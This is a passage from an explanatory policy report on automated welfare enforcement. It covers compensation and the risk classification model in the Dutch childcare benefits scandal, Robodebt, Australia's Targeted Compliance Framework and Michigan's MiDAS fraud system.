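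Suppose the mother in the earlier example received her €10,800 demand in 2014 and a final decision in 2024. She should have repaid only €180, so she lost €10,620. Adding that back, but leaving out interest, gives:

- Wrongly reclaimed allowance: €10,620
- Damages for the financial loss: 25 per cent of €10,620 = €2,655
- Damages for the time it took: 20 × €500 = €10,000
- Total: €23,275

Parents recognised as victims of the Dutch scandal receive at least €30,000, with smaller awards raised to that amount. About 60 per cent of them received exactly €30,000, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The average award was €40,418, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000.

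The €30,000 minimum let officials pay parents before calculating each one's loss. After passing the first check, 3,337 parents took the minimum and declined a full assessment.

These basic awards come to less than €1.8 billion, but the government had spent about €6.9 billion on the whole operation by the end of 2025 and had budgeted €11.3 billion in total. The rest includes money for clearing parents' other debts, help from municipalities, further damages and a staff of nearly 1,900. It also covers payments of €10,000 to each eligible former partner and up to €10,000 to each child, which 115,368 children had received.

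The total cost is still uncertain. In March 2026, officials told parliament they did not expect it to exceed €11.6 billion, according to answers copied on berthub.eu (2026). By October, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* described the budget as heading towards €12 billion.

### Years of delay

Officials finished almost all the full assessments by the end of 2025, five years after the first parliamentary inquiry reported. By then people had lodged 19,903 objections to decisions in the compensation schemes, and officials had closed 11,200 of them. Nearly half of the closed objections ended without a formal decision, often because the two sides reached an agreement. When officials did issue a decision, they upheld the objection fully or partly in 37 per cent of cases.

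Claims for further damages have taken the longest. A committee used to assess each parent's actual losses, but Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the repair operation, told parliament that clearing the queue this way would take at least another ten to twenty years. The government now directs parents to two quicker routes that use standard amounts. Parents can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which calculates the damages, or list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel.

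Parents can get an offer through the website within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long. Four out of five parents still choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Perhaps many of them want to tell someone what happened, after years in which the tax office did not ask. In September 2026 SGH was completing around 300 claims a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027.

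Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was likely to miss the target. The courts have limited power to speed up the process. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the system had not complied with the law because it could not handle so many parents on time.

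### Compensation for parents who were not victims

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the operation and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If the figure is right, the government paid these parents at least €600 million.

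The dispute is about whether the tax office wrote to parents before stopping their allowances. The government had decided that stopping an allowance without first writing showed bias, because the parent had no chance to prove her claim. The tax office kept a database of letters sent and received, but officials did not use it when they assessed parents. They assumed it was incomplete and believed parents who said they had received nothing.

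NRC's sources said that staff had warned from the start that many of these parents had in fact received letters, but that senior officials and politicians had ignored the warnings. In early 2026 the government's own auditors found the database reliable. In its progress report, the ministry acknowledged that this could call the lawfulness of some of the spending into question.

The ministry told NRC that it could not say how many parents had wrongly received compensation without reassessing every file. In a formal reply to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued the database shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. Officials also recognised bias on other grounds, such as asking for too many documents, failing to request a missing one,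 or cutting an allowance over the slightest irregularity. They did not record missing letters as a separate ground, so the records do not show how many parents qualified for that reason alone.

Palmen makes a good point about the letters. The department also wrote to the CAF 11 parents and still treated them unfairly, so a parent who was sent a letter may still be a victim. This makes the figure of 20,000 uncertain, but it does less to answer the broader charge that officials recognised many parents as victims on an assumption they could have checked. Only reassessing the files would settle the number, and Palmen has refused to do that because it would be impractical, cause distress and delay the remaining work.

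Parents who were compensated by mistake will keep the money and can still apply for further damages, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The article adds that the mistaken awards delayed help for real victims. Palmen does allow officials to use the database in objections and court cases, so a parent who challenges a decision may face evidence that nobody used against a parent who accepted one.

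### Why errors on this scale are hard to undo

The Dutch compensation rule was over-inclusive in much the same way as the all-or-nothing approach that had caused the harm. Both let officials decide a case on a missing document without finding out what had actually happened. The all-or-nothing approach had held the missing document against the parent. Under the compensation rule, a parent could qualify as a victim if officials did not produce a letter, even if the tax office had sent one.

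The compensation rule is easier to defend because its mistakes do people less harm. Wrongly paying someone €30,000 costs taxpayers money, while wrongly refusing a victim adds a second injustice to the first. But a generous rule also attracts more applicants and takes up staff time. When the cabinet decided to pay compensation, it expected several thousand victims, but it received nearly 70,000 applications.

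Australia could refund debts without checking who had really been overpaid, because the debts were unlawful for the same reason. As a result, some people who had received too much benefit also got money back. In the Netherlands, the wrong often lay in how officials had treated a particular parent, so even a simplified scheme had to look at individual cases.

In summer 2026 the Dutch government opened an individual calculation for parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts. It is more exact but requires more evidence. Officials do not presume that the scandal caused a particular loss, so parents again bear the burden of proof, which many could not meet the first time. They have to make a plausible case for both the cause and the amount. Someone who lost her job in 2014 may need to show, twelve years later, that she lost it because of a repayment demand.

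In a separate Australian case, parliament changed the law instead of trying to recalculate every debt. Before December 2020, officials used an unlawful method called income apportionment to assign people's wages to benefit periods. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* describes a bill to make that method valid retrospectively, waive some debts and set up a resolution scheme for people affected by the method. The resulting act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) covers earnings as far back as July 1991, and many people could not be expected to find payslips from that long ago. Parliament expressly excluded Robodebt averaging from the act, so those debts remain unlawful.

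## How far software caused the harm

The Dutch government has paid the parents its officials wronged, but in December 2024 it had not decided whether it also owed anything to people simply because its software had selected them for checks. That depends on how being selected affected them. Officials, outside auditors and the data protection authority have repeatedly examined the tax office's risk classification model since 2020. Their findings make it possible to separate the model's role in the scandal from that of the staff who handled the claims it selected.

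### How the model scored claims

The Benefits department ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on claims for childcare and rent allowance. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), and the Ministry of Finance (Ministerie van Financiën) explained how it worked in a letter to parliament in November 2021. The department's own staff built the first version. From 2013 to 2016, the department also hired an analytics manager from the consultancy Deloitte to develop it further, according to a hearing transcript from the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

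Each month the department's computers prepared draft decisions on claims. Before any money went out, the model gave each draft a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the claim contained an error. It used several dozen indicators, which for childcare included the type of care, the distance between the family's home and the childcare address, and the claimant's income, age, number of children and existing allowance debts. The score also depended on whether the claimant had a partner and, until October 2018, whether they were a Dutch citizen.

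Staff trained the model on thousands of claims that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The model identified indicator values that were more common among the incorrect claims. If officials had found more errors when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, for example, it treated a longer distance as a sign of risk. An indicator that separated the two groups well got more weight, and a value that was typical of correct claims lowered the risk score. Staff retrained the model with newer examples over the years, so the weights changed and some indicators dropped out.

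The model therefore learned what officials counted as an incorrect claim. The parent's own contribution was one of its strongest indicators, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid only a small share. Some of the newer training examples were claims the model had selected, which can entrench a pattern because officials find errors only in the claims they check. Staff also added randomly chosen claims, which should have reduced that problem.

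The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. In principle, staff checked every claim that scored above 0.8, then worked down the list as far as staffing allowed. The department held back its decision during these checks. New claimants could wait several months for their first payment, and the ministry accepted that this could get them into financial trouble. Existing recipients kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

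The model was never used to decide whether anyone was entitled to an allowance. The official who received the file did not know the score or why the claim had been selected for review. The official checked the claim against the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong.

It was partly meant to protect families, since an error caught in February costs them less than one found after the year has ended. But the ministry admitted that the checks themselves had often led to large repayment demands, because a small fault could have serious consequences under the strict reading of the law. Staff also lost documents that parents had sent, or failed to record them, and then wrongly cut the allowance.

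### Citizenship as a risk factor

The data protection authority found that the Benefits department had handled nationality data unlawfully in three ways. The department had kept unneeded records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship as an indicator in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority also judged the last two practices discriminatory, because singling out people by nationality was not a reasonable or proportionate way to achieve the department's aims. The Ministerie van Financiën accepted the conclusions, and the authority fined the minister in December 2021.

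The model classified claimants as either Dutch or not Dutch. Someone with Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, while a Swede and a Ghanaian both counted as not Dutch. Being classified as not Dutch raised a claim's score but could not by itself put the claim at the top of the list. Staff had included citizenship partly because of the Bulgarian benefit fraud of 2013, and partly because in their experience foreign claimants had more trouble with the forms and made more mistakes. The deputy ombudsman questioned its use that same year and concluded that the rules were not designed to discriminate but could do so in practice.

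Foreigners must meet the extra condition of living in the country lawfully. The model had no indicator for lawful residence and used citizenship instead, which raised the scores of many people who met every condition.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further than the authority and called the model racial profiling. Amnesty argued that treating foreign citizenship as a risk assumes that people of the same nationality share habits that make them more likely to break the rules. Racial profiling is harder to establish than discrimination by nationality, because the citizenship indicator scored Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities the same as other Dutch citizens. But an indicator can affect ethnic groups differently without naming them, and at least one other indicator did so too. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged a link between nationality and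 the age of a person's citizen service number, which the department had included as an indicator of how long someone had been in the Netherlands.

Amnesty's other main objection was that the model was a "black box". Officials could not see why it had given a claim a high score, so they could not explain the score to the parent, who then had no way to contest it. Amnesty called the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and did not argue that all the harm came from discrimination. Amnesty International (2026) has since reviewed risk profiling in several countries and concluded that the practice, which governments increasingly automate, has in many cases led to human rights violations.

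Removing citizenship from the model would not have made it neutral. In *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, ministry analysts compared about 79,000 people whose claims officials had checked after selection with everyone who received the allowances. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were all over-represented among those selected. Among childcare claimants, 23 per cent of those selected had a partner, compared with 86 per cent overall. Those selected received an average of €1,172 in social assistance, compared with €123 for all claimants. The analysts thought that changing any one characteristic would have left most people in the highest-scoring group, because their other characteristics also raised their scores. Low-income parents receive the largest allowances, which explains part of the pattern, but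 the ministry could not rule out bias.

### What happened after selection

From 2014 to 2019 the risk classification model selected 20,022 childcare claimants. Officials stopped the allowance for 9,108 of them and reduced it for 5,764, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an analysis the Benefits department released in January 2024. The model selected some claimants more than once. Across all checks, officials stopped the allowance in 39 per cent of cases, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent.

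The model predicted fairly well which claims officials would cut, which made it look good at finding wrong claims. But officials could stop an allowance because they had no documents, without finding that the parent had no right to it. They asked for documents in 18,306 checks and received none in 7,946. By law they had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping payment. In about two thirds of the cases they stopped, they had sent a request but no reminder. It is unknown how many of the parents whose claims were cut were entitled to the money.

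The number of checks depended on how many staff were available, so without the model officials would probably have checked about as many claims but chosen them in some other way. The model mainly determined who had to wait and produce proof. It could still have added to the total harm by sending officials more files with faults.

Suppose officials check 1,000 claims, and every faulty one is like that of the mother in the earlier example, who left €200 of her fees unpaid. If they choose at random they find 200 such claims, and if they use the model they find 600. Under a proportional rule each mother repays €180, and under the all-or-nothing approach she repays €10,800:

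| | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | €36,000 | €108,000 |
| All-or-nothing approach | €2,160,000 | €6,480,000 |

In this invented case, the model triples the total and the rule multiplies it by 60. A more accurate model therefore does more damage if the rule is harsh enough.

The Benefits department later tested whether its officials had treated the model's selections more severely than other files. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff who had not worked on the model's cases went through 2,400 old files, half of them selected by the model. Two professors, one of psychology and one of statistics, checked the design and the results. The childcare comparison group consisted of claims that officials had checked because the allowance was high:

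| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a high allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Parent did not reply in full | 221 | 197 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Officials phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Officials marked the parent for future manual checks | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Parent later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

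The department concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment of the model's cases. But staff drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased allowances for both groups, so the sample cannot show whether officials stopped the model's cases more often. Staff also did not judge whether any decision was right, and the comparison group for rent allowance was unsuitable. The childcare figures do suggest that officials handled files in much the same way however they had been selected. Officials seldom sent reminders to either group.

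The study also covered the tax office's fraud blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, in which staff recorded signs of possible fraud. The office shut the list down in February 2020 because it broke data protection rules in several ways. Within a year of the check, the Benefits department had entered 17 of the 600 parents selected by the model and 24 of the 600 in the comparison group, so selection by the model doesn't seem to have made parents more likely to be listed. The study did not examine how the list affected the people on it. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry criticised the spreading of both unlawfully processed data and risk scores.

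By January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of the childcare claimants selected by the model, or 22 per cent, as victims of the scandal. The 43,753 parents recognised in total equal less than 8 per cent of the about 583,000 households that receive childcare allowance at any one time, and an even smaller share of all those that received it over the years. Parents whom the model selected were clearly more likely than other parents to become victims, although some would have been at greater risk anyway.

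But those 4,451 are only about a tenth of all recognised victims. The true overlap is probably a little larger, because the government recognised more parents after the analysis and the data exclude 2013, the model's first year. Even so, most of the recognised parents seem to have got into trouble without the model. Officials had adopted the all-or-nothing approach in 2009, four years before the model existed.

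### What scholars blame

Carney observes that writers on Robodebt largely agree about the harm but disagree about how much law, bureaucracy and technology each contributed. Some of the disagreement is over definitions. Carney counts a system as automated decision-making only if it effectively replaces a human decision, a definition that includes Robodebt's online phase but excludes the Dutch model. Amnesty's definition includes both because it covers software that supports any step in a decision.

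Some scholars treat automation as central to the harm. The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that as agencies computerise, discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. Designers have to decide in advance how to treat everybody, so they cannot respond to something odd in a file as a caseworker can. Robodebt's online phase fits this description well. The Dutch scandal fits it only partly, because the model's designers influenced who came under suspicion but did not decide the consequences of a missing signature.

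The shift may also be less complete than the theory implies. Carney's earlier book chapter, *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), describes software in Ontario that replaced welfare caseworkers as decision-makers. The caseworkers then found complicated ways around it to regain much of their discretion.

Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak, who also study Dutch administration, focus more on how information systems exclude people. Agencies copy each other's records, and a person can lose a benefit because of an entry that the official handling their case did not make and cannot correct. Such entries can last for years. The Dutch population register stopped recording Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but the Benefits department had already copied them, and six years later its system still held them for 110,000 people. Robodebt had a similar weakness, because if an employer reported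 a few months' work as a full year, the error passed through the tax office to Centrelink.

Paul Henman, an Australian scholar of social policy, takes the opposite view. His 2025 article is subtitled, as Carney cites it, "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". He points instead to a public service that was "overly responsive", a phrase from Andrew Podger's report to the royal commission. Robert van Krieken (2024) describes Robodebt as a case of organised ignorance, meaning ignorance that an organisation produces and not just a gap in what it knows. The documents contain strong evidence for both accounts in the conduct of officials. Officials removed the word "averaging" from a brief to ministers, and the anti-corruption investigators later found that two senior officials had intentionally misled others.

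In the Netherlands, the political explanation is that the harm came from the fraud policy ministers and MPs demanded. The Tweede Kamer's final report on the 2024 inquiry has a section on how the "perverse incentives" of business cases made that policy harsher. Those incentives applied whether or not software chose which files to check.

Maarten Bouwmeester, whose work Carney draws on, examines why parliamentary and judicial control did not stop such schemes. His reasons include the secrecy of the systems, political pressure for strict conditions on welfare, and a lack of legal aid. The Dutch data protection authority's investigation shows how slow a check can be. When it asked the tax office about nationality in 2017, the office replied that it held no data on Dutch claimants' second nationalities and did not select claims by nationality. The head of the Benefits department did not correct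 this until April 2019. Such failures better explain why the harm went on for years than how it began.

Some of these accounts can be true at the same time. A minister can want savings, software can make a cheap method available, and a court can fail to object. But the accounts differ on what would have happened if people had done the same work by hand, which people in both countries sometimes did.

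### Averaging by staff and by computer

Automation was probably not the main reason Robodebts were wrong, because there is little reason to think that debts staff calculated by averaging were more accurate. The student in the earlier example gets the same false debt whether an officer or a computer divides her wages by 26. Averaging had also already become far more common under the manual programme of 2015.

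Carney's chapter supports this reading. "Automation as such has not been the issue," he writes, and he credits earlier computer systems with preventing serious errors while the agency cut staff and lost experienced people. He blames the later rush to go digital, along with failures of governance, design, ethics and law. But the chapter also describes problems with the earlier systems. The programs that calculated debts before Robodebt printed pages of acronyms that clients could hardly understand, and busy officers could miss a simple typing error in them.

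The software clearly increased the number of cases. If officers had kept to their old pace of about 20,000 files a year from July 2015 until November 2019 and raised an averaged debt on every file, they would have produced about 88,000 debts, roughly a ninth of the actual 794,000.

But that comparison overstates the software's role, because dividing annual income by 26 takes much less time than getting pay records from an employer. Officers who averaged income in every case could have handled far more than 20,000 files. Nobody knows how many more, so the software's share of the harm cannot be calculated from the record.

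A better argument for blaming automation is that the government might never have approved the scheme without it. The expected savings depended on minimising contact with staff, and a version that needed thousands of extra officers would have looked much less attractive in a budget. On this view, the software reduced the cost of issuing false debts, though it did not make the individual debt false. This is plausible but speculative, because cabinet never had to decide whether to approve a version without automation. The royal commission judged that removing people was a key factor, which is easier to defend as an explanation for the scale of the harm than for the error in each debt.

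### Group investigations and the model's selections

In the Netherlands, staff selected some parents for investigation and a software model selected others. In CAF 11, staff knew that the parents were clients of a suspected childminding agency, and the department decided to stop their payments before asking for proof. When the model selected a file, staff did not know why, existing allowances continued during the check, and 37 per cent of checks left the parent with the same amount or more.

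Hiding the score from officials, which Amnesty criticised, may therefore have spared some parents the prejudice that the CAF 11 parents faced. It did not protect them from the all-or-nothing approach, which officials followed until the end of 2019 regardless of how a file had reached them.

The two methods also overlapped. The finance ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the model had played no part in the department's CAF investigations, and had to correct this four months later. A team that screened reports of organised fraud had been adding the risk scores to its assessments. The accountancy firm PwC then traced how far this had gone, and the Ministerie van Financiën summarised its findings in June 2023:

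- The scores helped officials decide to pursue three reports of suspected fraud.
- Officials gave the scores as a reason for opening two more cases. One went ahead, and they investigated 41 people and stopped at least one allowance for 15 of them.
- In another two cases they used the scores as one criterion for testing a sample, and then investigated 130 people.
- For joint inspections with other agencies, the department put forward 107 addresses partly because of the scores, 56 of them for no other reason. Allowances changed at 11 of the 107.

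Staff had kept no log of informal requests for scores, so there may have been other cases. PwC found no sign that the scores had left the Benefits department.

The comparison shows only that people working without the model did the same kind of harm to parents, and that in CAF 11 they began with more suspicion. The model still contributed to the harm, because it sent thousands of parents, most of them single and many on low incomes, to officials who were applying a ruinous rule.

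### When officials chose for themselves

Dutch fraud officials had a good deal of discretion, and they used some of it to single out people by nationality. Giving officials more discretion, which both scandals seem to support, may therefore not prevent this kind of harm.

In one case, tax inspectors found false deductions for charitable gifts in the income tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and the inspectors suspected somebody was taking advantage of the people named in them. In January 2014 the Benefits department responded by collecting data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had claimed an allowance since the start of 2013, including 6,047 childcare claimants. Its analysts found no clear link between abuse and nationality. The tax office said it had not investigated these claimants further,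 but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this.

A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, officials pulled data on all 363 Bulgarians who had claimed childcare allowance between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. They classed 246 as risky and decided to write to them. They did this without instructions from an algorithm. The department had no fixed policy for following up such an analysis, and staff relied mainly on their own expertise and experience. The tax office later admitted it had gone too far.

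These cases show that officials can use their freedom against people as well as for them. They do not show that officials would have used a hardship clause unfairly, because choosing whom to investigate is different from having discretion to soften an outcome. The marks for future manual checks are a milder example. The guidelines were unclear about when to mark a parent, and in the department's sample staff marked 39 per cent of the model's childcare cases and 31 per cent of the comparison group. They seldom asked those parents for new documents afterwards.

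The childcare model stopped using citizenship before the fraud staff stopped using nationality. The citizenship indicator lost weight as staff fed in more correct claims from foreigners, and it dropped out in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Managers did not stop staff from requesting nationality data in fraud cases until June 2019. This does not show that the software was fair, since the rent version kept using citizenship until April 2019 because it still helped slightly to predict errors there.

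## What other automated enforcement systems have shown

Both scandals suggest that officials need discretion, but neither shows what happens when a legislature adds it to a system that is already automated. The Australian parliament did this in April 2022 by giving officials the power to spare job seekers from losing their benefits. For more than two years officials did not use that power, and their computer system went on cancelling payments.

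### How a job seeker loses a payment

Australians on unemployment benefits have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for missing them since 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Most job seekers also deal with a provider, an outside organisation that is contracted to help them find work and that records any obligations they miss.

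The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the framework's stages. A job seeker who misses a requirement without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, her provider interviews her to check whether the requirements suit her, and after five, Services Australia makes a similar check. If the agency decides she can meet them, she enters the Penalty Zone. There, she loses one week's payment for her first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for her second. For the third, Services Australia cancels her benefit, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

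Suppose a woman who already has two of these penalties oversleeps, misses a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon. She has no reasonable excuse. At the lowest rate of the main unemployment benefit in 2025, A$715.10 a fortnight, cancellation would cost her about A$1,430.

### A discretion that changed nothing

Before April 2022 the law required officials to reduce or cancel the benefit in a case like hers. The amendment changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected her excuse also had to consider whether losing the benefit was a suitable response to what she had done. The memorandum explaining the bill gave almost the same example, of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day.

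Officials continued to consider only whether a person had an acceptable excuse. Once an official had rejected the excuse and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. The software had no step for weighing the person's circumstances before cancelling, and officials did not weigh them either, although the law required it. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Some of them might have lost their benefit anyway if an official had weighed their circumstances.

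These job seekers therefore had a form of human review, but not the discretion that parliament had provided.

### Why both agencies missed the error

DEWR had meant the amendment to give existing practice a better legal basis and did not expect any process to change. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that it had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

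Services Australia came closest to spotting the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated in an email that the bill would support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Quality checks missed the error too. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law and policy, but assumed that automatic cancellation did. The Ombudsman's office had made a similar mistake over Robodebt in 2017. To find this kind of error, somebody has to compare what the software does with the statute.

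Outside lawyers eventually noticed the error in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it learned of the error, but said the draft advice was reason enough to act in March. The delay left job seekers at risk of wrongful cancellations.

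DEWR did not announce the pause at the time, and it first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically even after the secretary of DEWR, Natalie James, had decided to halt cancellations. They were cancelled under a separate provision for people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of being told to. James paused that provision on 24 September 2024.

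The 2022 act had also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, bias, transparency and privacy. The department drafted one in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt royal commission reported, it postponed the work so that the rules would match a planned government-wide approach to automated decisions, which was meant to prevent another Robodebt. The delay left job seekers without protections that parliament had already ordered. The Ombudsman thought the department could have made the rules and revised them later.

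### Faults in the software

The 964 unlawful cancellations came from software that worked as designed but no longer matched the law. The system also had bugs, two of which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. DEWR's technical staff found the first in April 2020, but the department did not release fixes for the two bugs until August and September 2023. The fixes then caused a third bug, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. A fourth bug had existed since 2018 and put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

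DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to compare the system with the department's policy and business rules. Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and out of line with the legislation, and could not assure the department that the system's decisions were sound. The Australian Council of Social Service's statement *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* quotes the review as finding that penalties and suspensions "are automatically applied without sufficient safeguards". Brookes, in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, describes the almost entirely automated system as an international outlier.

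Some of the review's footnotes and references were wrong, and Deloitte (2025) apologised to James in October for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". The corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), states that the changes did not affect the findings. There is good reason to accept the main findings, since the Ombudsman reached similar conclusions from the agencies' own documents and DEWR agreed that the system had not properly reflected the law. The comparison with other countries lacks this independent support.

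### The decisions people made

All 964 people had a provider at the time of the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined how providers and officials had treated job seekers before the software acted. The report makes it hard to blame automation alone.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. After speaking to the job seekers, officials rejected 27 per cent of the reports, or about 4,900. The two most common reasons, each accounting for about a fifth of the rejections, were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up on the wrong day. In 7 per cent of the rejected cases, the job seeker had not missed any requirement.

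Talking to job seekers before penalising them therefore prevented many mistakes. But the conversation came after the payment had stopped, because a reported failure in the Penalty Zone triggered an immediate automatic suspension. Job seekers outside the zone had five business days to explain themselves before a suspension. Officials also looked only at the latest failure. Job seekers could not appeal the demerits that had brought them to the Penalty Zone or the assessment that had placed them there.

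The outcome of the conversation also depended on how well people could speak for themselves. From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who had collected enough demerits to face the Penalty Zone. It found that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements their providers had set, usually based on new information they disclosed. The Ombudsman's staff observed some of Services Australia's interviews and found the background information from providers minimal and generic. A job seeker who was unwilling to tell a stranger about an illness or a family crisis was likely to do worse.

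This may partly explain who lost their benefits. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. The figures do not show whether First Nations job seekers received more demerits, had more trouble getting an excuse accepted, or both.

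DEWR had evidence that providers were making mistakes. When it reviewed the failures they had recorded, it removed nearly one in five. In early 2024 it found that in 54 per cent of the provider interviews it checked, the provider had not followed the correct procedure for changing requirements that a job seeker could not meet. Yet over two years it put only one performance improvement plan in place. When it lacked the data to rate a provider on a measure, it gave a "moderate" rating, which means the provider is meeting expectations.

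### Compensation and the partial restart

DEWR reviewed each unlawful cancellation to assess whether the person would have kept the benefit if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended 651 immediate payments, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,964. The average was about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' benefit.

People DEWR turned down could send more information. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found this unfair because it made job seekers gather old evidence about an error the agencies had made and then taken years to correct. The first letter did not tell people when their benefit had been cancelled.

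A larger dispute concerns the people who did not get back in touch within four weeks. The Ombudsman's December report cites a Guardian article that put the number of illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000. DEWR's defence, in its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (October 2025), is that these people received up to four messages over about four weeks, and that in earlier data a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later.

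Many of them may have stopped needing the benefit, so 300,000 cancellations would not mean 300,000 people left without money. But DEWR's argument is about how much harm the cancellations did and does not show that they were lawful. It also barely addresses the minority who had not found work, who may have missed the messages because they were ill or homeless.

This is one of the two parts of the framework that DEWR restarted on 26 October 2026:

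| Decision | Paused from | Status after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures (the 964 people) | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancellation for leaving or losing a job through one's own conduct | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Reduction for repeated failures | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Resumed |
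| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 5 July 2025 | Paused |

Before the restart, the department cleared all recorded failures and lifted every active suspension. Job seekers now have five business days before a suspension to give a valid reason or start meeting the requirements again, as the Ombudsman had wanted for people in the Penalty Zone. DEWR also fixed a fifth bug in the software, which had been cutting the four-week period short by two days. A provider must now declare that it is satisfied a person refused work before it suspends the payment.

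Simon Duggan, the current secretary, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the repair would take a long time because it was complex, according to the Shepparton News. In August, Duggan (2026) said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected the remaining parts to resume in the first quarter of 2027. He added that the government had committed to involving people in key parts of the process and to using discretion properly where the law requires it.

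The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026, so automated systems are again helping to cancel benefits before the department has made the rules that parliament required four years earlier. Compensation has become somewhat easier to seek. People still have to claim it, but in October DEWR began inviting those most likely to qualify to apply, for non-financial as well as financial losses.

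### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and impose penalties for it. The Australian figures do not allow a comparison between penalties that a person had considered and penalties that no one had, but this earlier system comes closer to allowing one.

MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with wage records from their employers. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. It could treat a missing answer as proof of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. Claimants who sued also alleged that the software spread earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. If so, MiDAS averaged income as Robodebt did, but over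 a shorter period, and also accused people of fraud.

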